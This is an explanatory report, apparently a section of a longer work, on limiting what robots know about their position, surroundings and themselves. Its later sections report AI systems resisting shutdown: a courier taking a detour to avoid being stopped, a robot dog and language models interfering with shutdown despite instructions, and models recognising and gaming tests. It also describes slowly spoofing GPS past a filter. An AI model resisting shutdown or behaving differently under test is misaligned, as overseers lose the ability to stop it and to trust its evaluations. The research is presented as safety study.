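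Sometimes the answer depends on what the robot knows at the start. Let δ = 2 again, with limits of 2.5 and 4.7. A robot that starts with L = 2.5 can let the stretch grow to 4.5, split it to get 3.25, split again to get about 2.6, and repeat these steps indefinitely. A robot that starts at 2.9 fails on its first step, because its only options, 2.45 and 4.9, are both outside the limits. Both starting points are within the limits, so an engineer who checked only the limits would miss the difference.

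A hospital could face this problem with a robot that keeps track of a confused patient who wanders. Nurses need to know which wing the patient is in, but a stalker who has broken into the robot should not be able to learn which room. The model is too simple to apply directly. It has no probabilities, so it treats every point in the stretch alike, and a poacher who knows where pandas like to feed could guess a panda's location better than L suggests. Zhang and Shell also let the robot place its dividing points anywhere at each step, and they know of no physical sensor that works like their version with several dividing points.

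### When the robot has to know the secret

A robot sometimes has to learn a secret to do its job. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) describes a hypothetical robot that measures radioactivity at a nuclear site to check whether the site complies with a treaty. The site is either a pebble-bed reactor or a breeder reactor, and the type is secret. The robot has to find out the type, because the right place to measure depends on it. It does this by looking for a blue light, and then drives to the matching place.

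If the site's owner forbids the robot to learn the type, the robot doesn't know where to measure and can't do the inspection. The owner has to restrict what the robot discloses instead. This protects much less well against theft, because the robot now stores the secret.

Zhang and colleagues describe such a limit as an "information disclosure policy", a rule that turns each of the robot's actions and observations into the symbol that an outside observer receives. For example, "blue light" and "no blue light" could both become "checked", and a move towards either measuring place could become "moved", while the radioactivity result stays unchanged. The observer learns whether the site complies but can't use any single symbol to tell the two types apart.

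The sequence of symbols may still reveal the type. Suppose one measuring place is five moves away and the other eight. An observer who has learned the robot's plan can count the "moved" symbols to tell which place the robot went to. The robot could hide the difference by making three extra moves on the way to the nearer place. Because the disclosure rule works only with a suitable plan, the paper's algorithms can search for both together. They find a pair whenever one exists, but the researchers have run them only on small problems.

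Arms-control engineers have built instruments called information barriers on the same principle. Britain and Norway developed a prototype for checking nuclear warheads during dismantlement. A detector measures gamma rays from a closed container, the electronics compare the measurement with criteria both sides have agreed on, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The full measurement could reveal secrets of the weapon's design, so it stays inside the instrument.

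The host country may suspect that the box has a hidden memory that the inspectors will read later, and the inspectors may suspect that its light turns green whatever is in the container. An information barrier captures a detailed reading and then processes it, which Zhang and Shell rule out for the panda. It can work for warheads because both sides can examine the design and guard the instrument, whereas the robot tracking the panda is unguarded in a forest with poachers.

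### Filtered video for remote pilots

A household may want to keep secrets from the person steering its robot. In the early 2010s, robots could not do ordinary housework on their own, so some researchers proposed having remote workers steer them. The robotics company Willow Garage tried this in its Heaphy project, using workers from an online labour marketplace, but shut the project down partly over privacy concerns. *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) studied whether remote operators could work with degraded video.

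They first asked 50 volunteers what would worry them about a remotely steered robot at home. Two coders counted, on average, 22 answers that mentioned privacy and 18 that mentioned harm to people or property. The two worries conflict because a pilot who sees less is more likely to break something. Respondents were more concerned about bedrooms and bathrooms than about kitchens, and more about bank statements than about jewellery. Some had not foreseen the risks. One woman wrote that she had never thought of credit cards or mail as a privacy concern until the questions came up. A designer who only asks residents what to hide will therefore miss some risks.

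Much of the most sensitive information was in text, so Butler and colleagues chose four filters that make text hard to read without having to recognise any object:

| Filter | What it does to the picture | What the pilot still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Smooths away details below a certain size | Colours and rough shapes |
| Edge | Keeps only the lines between dissimilar regions | Outlines, without colour or shading |
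| Superpixel | Gives each patch of similar neighbouring pixels its average colour | Object boundaries and colours |
| Colour-skewed superpixel | Does the same, then shifts each hue to its opposite | Boundaries and shading, in false colours |

Another 47 volunteers looked at nine objects, including a credit card, a pregnancy test and an unmade bed, with and without the filters. They preferred the two superpixel filters for privacy. In a separate experiment, people used filtered video to steer a robot through a task. Butler and colleagues identified a filter that balanced privacy with performance for that task, and concluded that accepting a small loss in performance can greatly increase privacy. A strong filter also reduced performance less as the people steering gained experience. The survey respondents came from one university's email lists and were on average in their twenties, so their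 preferences may not match those of the older people who might need such a robot most.

Butler and colleagues chose filters that cover the whole picture because a human pilot's advantage was handling objects that computers could not yet recognise. Newer software can pick out and conceal particular objects, but neither kind of filter protects the household from someone who has broken into the robot. How well blur hides text also depends on distance. The researchers set theirs just strong enough to make most of the text in their test images illegible. If the pilot drives closer to a letter on the table, the words take up more of the picture and may be readable through the same blur.

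## Restricting a robot's knowledge of where it is

Keeping a robot from knowing its position is harder than leaving out its camera, because most robots can work out where they are in more than one way. Outdoors, the most direct way is satellite positioning, usually with the American system GPS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its orbit, and the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. The receiver needs four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the error of its clock. The result is an absolute position, a point on the Earth that doesn't depend on where the robot was before.

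Satellite signals often fail without anyone restricting them. Davidson, Vázquez and Piché (2009), in *Uninterrupted Portable Car Navigation System Using GPS, Map and Inertial Sensors Data*, cite driving tests in Hong Kong, Tokyo and New York in which a car could receive four satellites as little as 20% of the time. Reflections from buildings can also cause position errors of more than 100 metres. They therefore built a navigator that keeps working in tunnels and parking garages. The same navigator would keep working if someone switched off the satellite receiver.

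### What remains without the receiver

The navigator has accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and a gyroscope, which measures turns. It uses them for dead reckoning, updating its position many times a minute:

new north = old north + speed × cos(heading) × time step

new east = old east + speed × sin(heading) × time step

When a satellite fix arrives, a program called a Kalman filter compares it with the predicted position and moves the estimate towards the fix. The more uncertain the prediction, the further it moves the estimate. If the predictions keep missing in the same direction, the filter treats this as a constant error in a sensor and corrects for it. The navigator can also recalibrate itself without satellites whenever the car stops, which it detects from a much steadier accelerometer signal.

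Map matching adds another correction. For each nearby street, the software estimates the probability that the car is on it from the distance to the street, the car's heading, and whether the street connects to the previous one. On a straight road this corrects only sideways errors, but at a bend or junction it can also correct the position along the road. The software may pick the wrong street. Kinderby and Ridderstolpe combined dead reckoning with a road map for long satellite outages and added a step that revises earlier wrong guesses, though some drift remained.

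Disabling the receiver therefore stops the robot from getting new absolute positions. It still has its last fix, its relative position (how far and in which direction it has moved since then), and the sensor corrections it made using earlier fixes. If it also has a street map, a few distinctive turns may be enough to recover its absolute position.

### How fast the position drifts

Suppose an accelerometer has a constant error b. After t seconds the robot's estimate of its speed is wrong by b × t, and adding up the wrong speeds gives

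position error = ½ × b × t²

The error from wheel encoders grows with distance travelled, not with time. If they are wrong by 1%, the robot's position estimate is off by 5 metres after 500 metres, and it doesn't drift while the robot is parked.

| Time since the last correction | Accelerometer wrong by 0.01 m/s² | Wheels wrong by 1%, robot moving at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
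| 1 minute | 18 m | 0.6 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 6 m |
| 1 hour | 65 km | 36 m |

The wheel column assumes that the robot knows its heading. A heading that is wrong by one degree adds almost 9 metres of sideways error over 500 metres.

Real accelerometer-based navigation can be much less accurate than the figures in the table. For *An introduction to inertial navigation*, Woodman (2007) left a small commercial sensor unit motionless and made 500 one-minute recordings. After a minute, the calculated position had drifted by an average of 153 metres, almost all of it horizontally. The main cause was noise in the gyroscope, which made the unit's estimate of which way is up increasingly wrong. An error of just 0.05° in that estimate makes part of gravity look like a sideways acceleration of 0.0086 m/s². Adding magnetometers, which work like a compass, cut the average error to about 5 metres.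 Disabling GPS on two similar drones could therefore have very different effects if only one has a compass.

Solving the formula for time shows how long the restriction takes to work. The accelerometer in the table reaches a position error of 1 km after √(2 × 1,000 / 0.01) = 447 seconds, or about seven and a half minutes. The wheeled robot would have to drive 100 km to reach the same error.

### Capture, tracking and false signals

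One reason to restrict a robot's knowledge of its location is that somebody may capture the robot and learn where it has been. AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch* reports that US Air Force investigators found more than 2,000 location-tagged photographs on a drone and other devices after an illegal flight over Vandenberg Space Force Base. The photographs included aerial images of the base and pictures of sites in Texas, Arkansas and China. This record helped the investigators, but a thief could get the same kind of record from an honest operator's drone.

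A captured robot can reveal the location of its base even if its GPS receiver is switched off. If the robot has logged its movements, its captors can run the dead reckoning backwards from where they caught it. For a wheeled robot caught after a 500-metre trip, this would lead them to within about 5 metres of the base, assuming accurate heading data. To prevent this, the operator would have to disable GPS and also either stop the robot from logging its movements or erase the log regularly.

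A robot's position log can also reveal people's movements. If a care robot follows a patient around a building, its log records the patient's route, even if the robot has no camera.

Operators may also not want a robot to depend on a signal that others can block or fake. In *SAFEGUARD*, a NASA project on drone safety, Young, Dill and colleagues list jamming as one reason ordinary satellite receivers can't be relied on for safety-critical work. Turning off the receiver protects the robot from faked signals, but its position estimate then drifts.

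It's usually better to keep the receiver and reject fixes that don't match dead reckoning. An attacker can still try to shift the false position so slowly that the filter wrongly treats the difference as sensor error and corrects for it. If the filter tolerates an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², an attacker could in principle move the estimate 18 metres in one minute and 1.8 km in ten.

### Functions that need a position

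Hiding a robot's position from it also removes ways of controlling it, such as geofencing. Fortune (2015) describes how the geofence on DJI drones compared the drone's GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and kept the drone out of them. This can't work without a position to compare with the map.

Dead reckoning can enforce a fence for a short time if the robot stays further from the boundary as its uncertainty grows. If a drone with the accelerometer in the table is working over a field 500 metres across, its position estimate could be wrong by 250 metres after 224 seconds. Even an estimate in the middle of the field would then not guarantee that the drone is inside. A wheeled robot with a good heading could drive 25 km before its error could be that large.

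The designer has to choose what a geofenced robot does when it cannot determine its position. If it carries on, anyone can get it across the fence by covering its antenna, but if it stops or lands, anyone with a jammer can disable it.

A return-to-base routine needs the robot's current position and the position of the base, which an operator may want to hide from captors. DJI's drones return home when they lose contact with the controller or the battery is critically low. Nobody can steer a drone back after it loses contact, so an operator who removes the drone's position data needs another plan for a lost connection.

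Requirements to report location conflict most directly with the restriction. The US Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast their position while flying. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021), a drone with built-in Remote ID sends its serial number or a session number, its position, altitude and speed, the position of its control station, its emergency status and the time. Most phones within range can receive the message. The text of the rule on CustomsMobile requires the drone's reported position to be within 100 feet (30 metres) of its true position 95% of the time. The position error of a drone relying on the accelerometer in the table would exceed 30 metres after 78 seconds.

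The remote identification rule lets authorities find a drone and its pilot, but it gives the same information to everyone else nearby. An operator trying to keep a base secret can't broadcast where the pilot is standing. According to Open Exam Prep's *Remote Identification (Part 89)*, an add-on module sends the take-off point instead, but that still reveals the base if the drone took off there.

### DJI's change from barriers to warnings

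In January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that from January 13 its apps would display them as "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official FAA data. The pilot gets an alert near a zone but can fly on. This change removed a limit on what the drone does, but the drone still has the same information about its position.

DJI argued that pilots are responsible for where they fly, and that the old system delayed people who had permission. A pilot could get instant approval from the authorities but still have to wait for DJI to review an unlock request by hand, which was a particular problem for emergency services. The old zones around airports also didn't always match the FAA's. DJI added that regulators had chosen Remote ID and automated flight approvals over compulsory geofencing. The FAA confirmed to SAN that it doesn't require manufacturers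 to provide geofencing, but experts cited in The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* said the agency should consider requiring it.

A collision four days before the change shows weaknesses in both approaches. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), a man flew a drone at least 2.5 km towards the Palisades wildfire in Los Angeles while temporary flight restrictions were in force. He lost sight of the drone, and it hit a firefighting plane with two people on board. The collision made a hole in the wing, and the plane was out of service until it was repaired. DroneXL (2026) reports that his defence blamed the drone's geofence for failing to stop him. A geofence can only stop a drone from entering a temporary zone if somebody has added that zone to its map.

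Remote ID might not have helped either. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* notes that the drone weighed under 250 grams and may have been exempt, so the FBI expected to need other means to trace the pilot. It found him, and a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention and ordered him to pay about $156,000, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire gets mixed sentence* (2025).

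DJI had already introduced warnings in several European countries in 2024, and in November 2025 it began replacing its remaining no-fly zones worldwide with warnings. The FAA has relied on punishment. Its 2026 policy requires legal action when a drone flight endangers the public or violates airspace restrictions. The maximum fine is $75,000 per violation (FAA, 2026). In May 2026 the agency also proposed letting critical facilities apply for restricted airspace above their property. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) calls such a zone a "virtual no trespassing sign", which is fair, since it makes the flight illegal but doesn't physically stop the drone.

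It isn't clear whether the change has led to more dangerous flights. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 601 sightings from April to June 2026, compared with 320 in the previous three months. But sightings rise in warm weather, and there were 617 in the same months of 2025. These figures can't show the effect of DJI's change in the United States, because they all come from after it and count drones of every make.

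### Three places to keep the position

An operator who wants some of these controls without giving the robot full knowledge of its location can decide which device holds the position.

| Who has the position | Geofence | Return to base | Location report | What captors could find in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | Works while its software and receiver work | Works without a radio link | Yes | Its routes, its base and the fence |
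| Only a separate fence module | Works even if the main software fails, by stopping the robot | No | Yes, if the module has a transmitter | The fence, and any positions stored in the module |
| Only the operator | Works while the link works | Works while the link works | The operator can report it, but the robot can't broadcast it | Its movements, if it logs them |

A robot that knows its position can plan a route around a forbidden zone and keep working. However, the geofence that keeps it out usually shares the autopilot's software, sensors and processor. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues warn that if the autopilot fails, the fence fails with it. Their example is an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace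 around Washington. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, shows another aircraft that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and ended up at Bergen Peak in Colorado. People can also tamper with built-in limits. The Vandenberg investigators found messages in which the pilot discussed software hacks for altitude limits.

NASA's Safeguard is a small geofencing unit with its own positioning system that monitors a drone from on board. Before the flight, the operator loads one area the drone must stay in and any number of areas it must stay out of. Safeguard then calculates ε, the furthest the drone could travel if its motors lost power, and places a "terminate" line at that distance before the boundary. It places a warning line further back, at ρ × ε from the boundary, where ρ is a number above 1 that the operator chooses.

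For example, a drone 30 metres up takes about 2.5 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. At 8 m/s it would travel about 20 metres in that time, so the terminate line has to be at least that far from the boundary. At 2 m/s, 5 metres would be enough. Wind changes these distances, and Young and colleagues were still working on how to allow for it.

They tested Safeguard on a drone flying at this height and speed along a street towards a forbidden junction. On each of three attempts, the drone moved back when the warning reached the autopilot. In a second test the autopilot ignored every command, as it might after a failure. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate line, and the drone never entered the forbidden zone.

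NASA designed Safeguard to cope with failures, and the autopilot in these tests had its own position data. To use such a module as a restriction, an operator would remove the autopilot's receiver and keep the module's. The autopilot could still infer from each warning that a boundary is near, and a robot that logged where it received the warnings could gradually map the boundary. The operator could disconnect the warning line and keep only the terminate line, but then every approach to the boundary would end in a landing or a crash. If the module also broadcast Remote ID, a robot with an ordinary Wi-Fi or Bluetooth radio might receive its own position from the broadcast.

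The fence can be sensitive information, because a list of areas to avoid may reveal secret sites. Loading only the area the robot must stay in reveals less. Weight is another limit. Young and colleagues expected a rugged version of Safeguard to weigh about 8 ounces (227 grams), almost as much as the entire drone that hit the firefighting plane. Stevens and Atkins (2016) also propose a module with separate sensors, processor and software, and note that it adds to the cost of the aircraft.

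An operator can track a robot from outside, using radar, ceiling cameras or wall antennas, and send it commands such as "turn left" or "stop". Captors would find no coordinates in the robot, though they might find a log of its movements. The operator can enforce a fence and bring the robot home only while commands get through and the robot obeys them, so this design would have failed with the Fire Scout. Delays also matter, because a drone flying at 8 m/s travels 8 metres for every second a stop command takes to arrive.

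Operator-only positioning is more practical for the hospital courier than for a drone, because a courier that loses its link can stop in the corridor, while a drone has to come down on whatever is below it. The tracking still has to be precise enough to enforce the fence. If wall antennas locate the courier only to the nearest room, the operator can tell that it has entered the operating theatre but can't stop it at the door.

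## Restricting what a robot knows about itself

An operator who controls a robot from outside needs a stop command that the robot won't evade. Keeping the robot from knowing that anyone can stop it is one way to prevent evasion. Operators can also try to hide from a robot whether it is being tested. Both measures limit what the robot knows about itself, and most of the evidence about them comes from software. The only physical robot in the experiments below is a robot dog. The other systems were language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, with no robot body.

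### Why a robot might avoid its off switch

A robot can have a reason to avoid its off switch even if it has no fear of being switched off, because it can't reach its goal once somebody has stopped it. Suppose the courier earns 10 points for a delivery and nothing if a nurse stops it on the way. The usual corridor passes the nurses' station, where someone stops it on 20% of trips. A detour avoids the station but reduces the score by 1 point. A courier that knows about the stops expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 points from the corridor and 9 from the detour, so it takes the detour and the nurses lose their chance to stop it. A courier that doesn't know anyone can stop it expects 10 points from the corridor, so it drives past the station.

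The case for hiding the off switch therefore depends on two claims: that a robot unaware of the switch has no reason to interfere with it, and that the operator can keep the robot unaware.

An unaware robot has no reason to interfere with its shutdown deliberately, but it can do so by accident. The courier might choose a shorter route through a basement where the radio stop command doesn't reach, or park in front of a stop button on the wall. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers correct it or shut it down. Besides leaving the switch alone, such a system should, among other things, repair a broken shutdown button or at least report the fault, and a courier that doesn't know about the button can't do either.

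Keeping the robot unaware is the harder part. Soares and colleagues argue against building a system that has a reason to resist its makers and then blocking particular ways of resisting, because a sufficiently intelligent system may find a way its makers missed. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns bread. Hiding the button is such a block, since the courier's goal still gives it a reason to avoid being stopped once it learns that it can be.

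In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. In one solution, the metal tracks on the circuit board worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers, although nobody had given the circuit a receiver. An operator who removes a robot's known sources of information about its off switch could overlook another in the same way.

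A robot that learns from experience may learn to avoid being stopped without having any concept of a button. If nurses stop the courier on two of its first ten trips down the corridor, its average for that route is 8 points, and a program that only compares averages will switch to the detour. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds that agents can learn from other agents' interruptions as well as their own. If 24 couriers shared their experience, one trip by each would provide about five stops to learn from.

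### Making the robot indifferent to a stop

The operator can instead let the robot know about the switch and change its goal so that it gains nothing by avoiding a stop. Soares and colleagues analyse a version of this called utility indifference, which one of them, Stuart Armstrong, developed. The robot's payoff depends on whether someone presses the button:

payoff if nobody presses = normal payoff

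payoff if someone presses = shutdown payoff + f

f = expected normal payoff if nobody presses − expected shutdown payoff if someone presses

The shutdown payoff is highest when the robot shuts down as it should. Say the courier gets 0 for stopping properly and less for anything else. In the corridor its normal payoff is 10, so f is 10. The corridor is then worth 10 points whether or not a nurse stops the courier, while the detour is worth 9, so the courier drives past the station even though it knows about the nurses.

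The courier's behavior depends on the size of f. With a fixed bonus of 4 for being stopped, the corridor would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points, and the courier would still take the detour. With a bonus of 20, the corridor would be worth 12 points, and the courier could earn more by provoking the nurses into stopping it more often.

Soares and colleagues prove that, with the right f, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and until then acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will press it. Indifference is meant to produce the same behaviour as ignorance, but it doesn't fail when the robot finds out about the button.

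Indifference also has one of the drawbacks of ignorance. Suppose the courier can tow a motorised trailer, and connecting the trailer to the stop button takes time worth 0.1 points. An unaware courier skips the connection because it sees no use for one. An indifferent courier skips it too, because f rises to make up for whatever the courier would lose by failing to shut down completely. When a nurse presses the button, the courier stops and the trailer keeps going. Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent won't give up any fraction of a point, however small, to make the machines it builds or controls obey a shutdown command.

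Indifference can also give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, and because f is calculated from the payoff when the button isn't pressed, the agent would value this plan at 10. An agent that didn't know about the button would have no reason to build the arm. Soares and colleagues found no formula that avoided all these problems and left the question open.

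### Robots that learn while people interrupt them

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study the learning problem with an imaginary warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Fetching therefore earns an average of only 0.5 points per job, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the operator wants the boxes fetched.

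Their solution doesn't hide anything from the robot's sensors. When someone interrupts the robot, a substitute policy, such as standing still, takes over from its own policy for a while:

probability of an action = θ × I × (its probability under the substitute policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its probability under the robot's own policy)

Here I is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the situation or a signal from the operator calls for an interruption. θ limits how often an interruption takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

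Whether a robot has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that store a value for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the stored value towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action the robot actually takes

The number γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a person stops the robot, the next action it actually takes is standing still, so Sarsa lowers the value of whatever the robot did just before. Q-learning uses the best next action, so the stop doesn't lower the value of the actions that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one imposed on it.

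Another example in the paper shows what can happen without this property. One job gives 0.9 points a step, and nobody interrupts it. The other gives 1 point a step, but people may interrupt it. If γ is 0.5, the first job is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 points in total, and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75. A robot that takes interruptions into account therefore chooses the first job and stays there, so people never get to use the button even though the robot never touches it.

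The proof requires some interruptions to fail at first, because a robot that people always stop in the same place can't learn what lies beyond it. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/√n, where θ is the probability that a stop succeeds, n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With c = 1, one stop in ten would fail on the hundredth visit. A smaller c makes failures rarer but also gives the robot fewer chances to explore. An emergency stop has to work every time, so the operator would need a different mechanism for it.

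Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised agent that can learn to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so even a very intelligent agent need not resist interruption. But they don't know whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers use methods from this family to train language models, so the proof doesn't establish that a robot controlled by a language model would be safely interruptible.

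Sometimes the robot should know that a stop is coming. If the hospital shuts its couriers down at 2 a.m. every night, a courier that knows this can avoid setting off with a blood sample at 1:58. Orseau and Armstrong write that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, because the robot has to prepare for the stop without resisting it.

### The robot dog and the red button

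Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested shutdown on a real robot. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) dates the test to December 2025. According to Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

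When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two results are compatible. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it in the simulated trials.

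Researchers disagree about why language models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines an earlier Palisade experiment that involved only software. The DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the instructions that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

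Palisade's researchers had also tried clearer instructions in software. In the strongest of several prompts described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, they told the model that it must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. The instruction's wording and placement also affected the results. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

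Both sides could be right about different models. Ambiguity may fully explain what Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but it is a weaker explanation for a model that resists after being told that shutdown takes priority. Either way, a model can be a problem without valuing its own survival. The courier avoided the nurses' station only because doing so helped it finish its deliveries. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, since a clear instruction is easier than hiding the button and doesn't take any information away from the robot.

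Masking the button in the robot dog's camera images would probably prevent most of the resistance in Palisade's setup, because the model responded to seeing the button pressed and had one action left before the shutdown. But the model would be just as inclined to resist if it noticed another sign, such as a status message or someone saying "I'm turning it off". An instruction to allow shutdown also reveals that shutdown is possible, so an operator who gives one can't fully hide the switch.

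Masking would also hide evidence about the model's goals, as removing the supervisor sensor did with the courier. The operator should therefore test the model with the button in view. For actual use, the operator could make the button cut the power immediately, so that the model has no time to react to seeing the press, and put the switch on a separate device that the model can't control.

### Why testers want to hide the test

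An operator may also want to keep a robot from recognising a test, because a robot that recognises one may game it, as the diesel cars did in emissions tests. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

Evaluation awareness is now common in leading language models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the AI company Anthropic about its Claude models. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%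 for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often the models recognised tests but gave little or no estimate of how this changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the safety results are too optimistic, or by how much.

Testers can often tell from a model's written reasoning that it recognises a test, but this method may become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Many monitors read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. If testers suppress only the sentences in which a model mentions a test, they may lose this clue while the model still recognises the test.

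### Suppressing awareness inside the network

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to suppress models' awareness of being tested. They used QwQ-32B and three training stages of OLMo 3, all language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests consisted of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "This appears to be a test."

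A neuron in these models is a single number in the network's internal calculation. Feng and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences about testing and the rest of the same reasoning. They scored each neuron by

d = (average activity in test sentences − average activity elsewhere) / standard deviation

and ranked the neurons by the size of d, ignoring its sign. Then, while the model worked, they held the highest-ranked neurons at their average activity from outside the test sentences. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the model hasn't unlearned anything, and the effect ends when the researchers release the neurons.

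Without the intervention, the models mentioned being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of their answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced this to at most 1.4%, and the models did as well as before on tests of general ability. Fixing 5,000 randomly chosen neurons instead had little effect.

To check whether QwQ-32B still recognised tests without saying so, the researchers used a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the network's internal activity whether a text resembles a test or real use. Given one text of each kind, the probe ranks them correctly about 81% of the time. Its score fell after the intervention, even when the researchers kept the text the same. When they fixed 30,000 neurons, the score fell by 1.98 before the model had written anything, compared with 1.07 for random neurons. More than half of that drop could therefore come from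 disturbing so many neurons, whichever ones they were. The result suggests that the model's unspoken awareness of tests weakened, but not that it disappeared.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests when the researchers fixed 30,000 neurons. Among questions where it never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when they fixed random neurons instead. Removing mentions of a test can't explain this drop, because these responses had none to remove.

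Feng and colleagues suspected that the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. Earlier research had found that a network's internal activity tends to shift in a particular direction when it refuses. They therefore repeated the intervention but removed the part that would have moved the activity along this direction:

change applied = full change − part of the change along the refusal direction

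The model still rarely mentioned tests, but it refused more often than with the full intervention. By comparing the two versions with the unaltered model, the researchers estimated where the lost refusals came from:

| Possible cause | Share of the drop in refusals |
|---|---|
| The model no longer writes that it is in a test | 4–10% at most, and possibly none |
| Weaker silent awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |
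| Direct loss of the neurons' contribution to refusal | 48–57% |

Suppose refusals fall from 60% to 50% after a tester suppresses a model's awareness of being tested. By these estimates, about 5 of the 10 points would come from weakening refusal directly, and at most 4 or 5 from weaker silent awareness. A tester who attributed the whole drop to lost awareness could therefore mistake 50% for the model's real rate. The tester can reduce this problem by preserving the refusal direction or by fixing fewer neurons. With 1,000 neurons fixed, mentions of testing already fell significantly while refusals stayed close to their original level.

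Models may come to recognise tests through training. Of the three versions of OLMo 3, the two from the earlier training stages mentioned tests at similar rates. The version from the last stage, in which the model practises tasks with automatically checkable answers and is rewarded for success, mentioned them much more often. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to anticipate what evaluators reward, and that evaluation awareness may be a by-product. If so, a developer can give a robot this kind of self-knowledge without meaning to, and it may grow each time they train the policy further.

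The method may be hard to apply to robots because it needs access to the network and written reasoning that mentions tests, while a vision-language-action model may output only movements. The operator of a courier robot could instead make the test harder to recognise. A courier that could weigh its load might notice that the vials were empty, as they were in the Łódź pilot. Filling the vials and mixing test jobs in with ordinary deliveries would give it fewer clues.

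Another option is to accept that the model recognises tests and train it to behave the same way anyway. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and quotes Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which include behaving consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This resembles making a robot indifferent to its off switch. A tester can then check the training by suppressing the model's awareness of tests and comparing its behaviour with and without that awareness. The deployed model can keep its self-knowledge.

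### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

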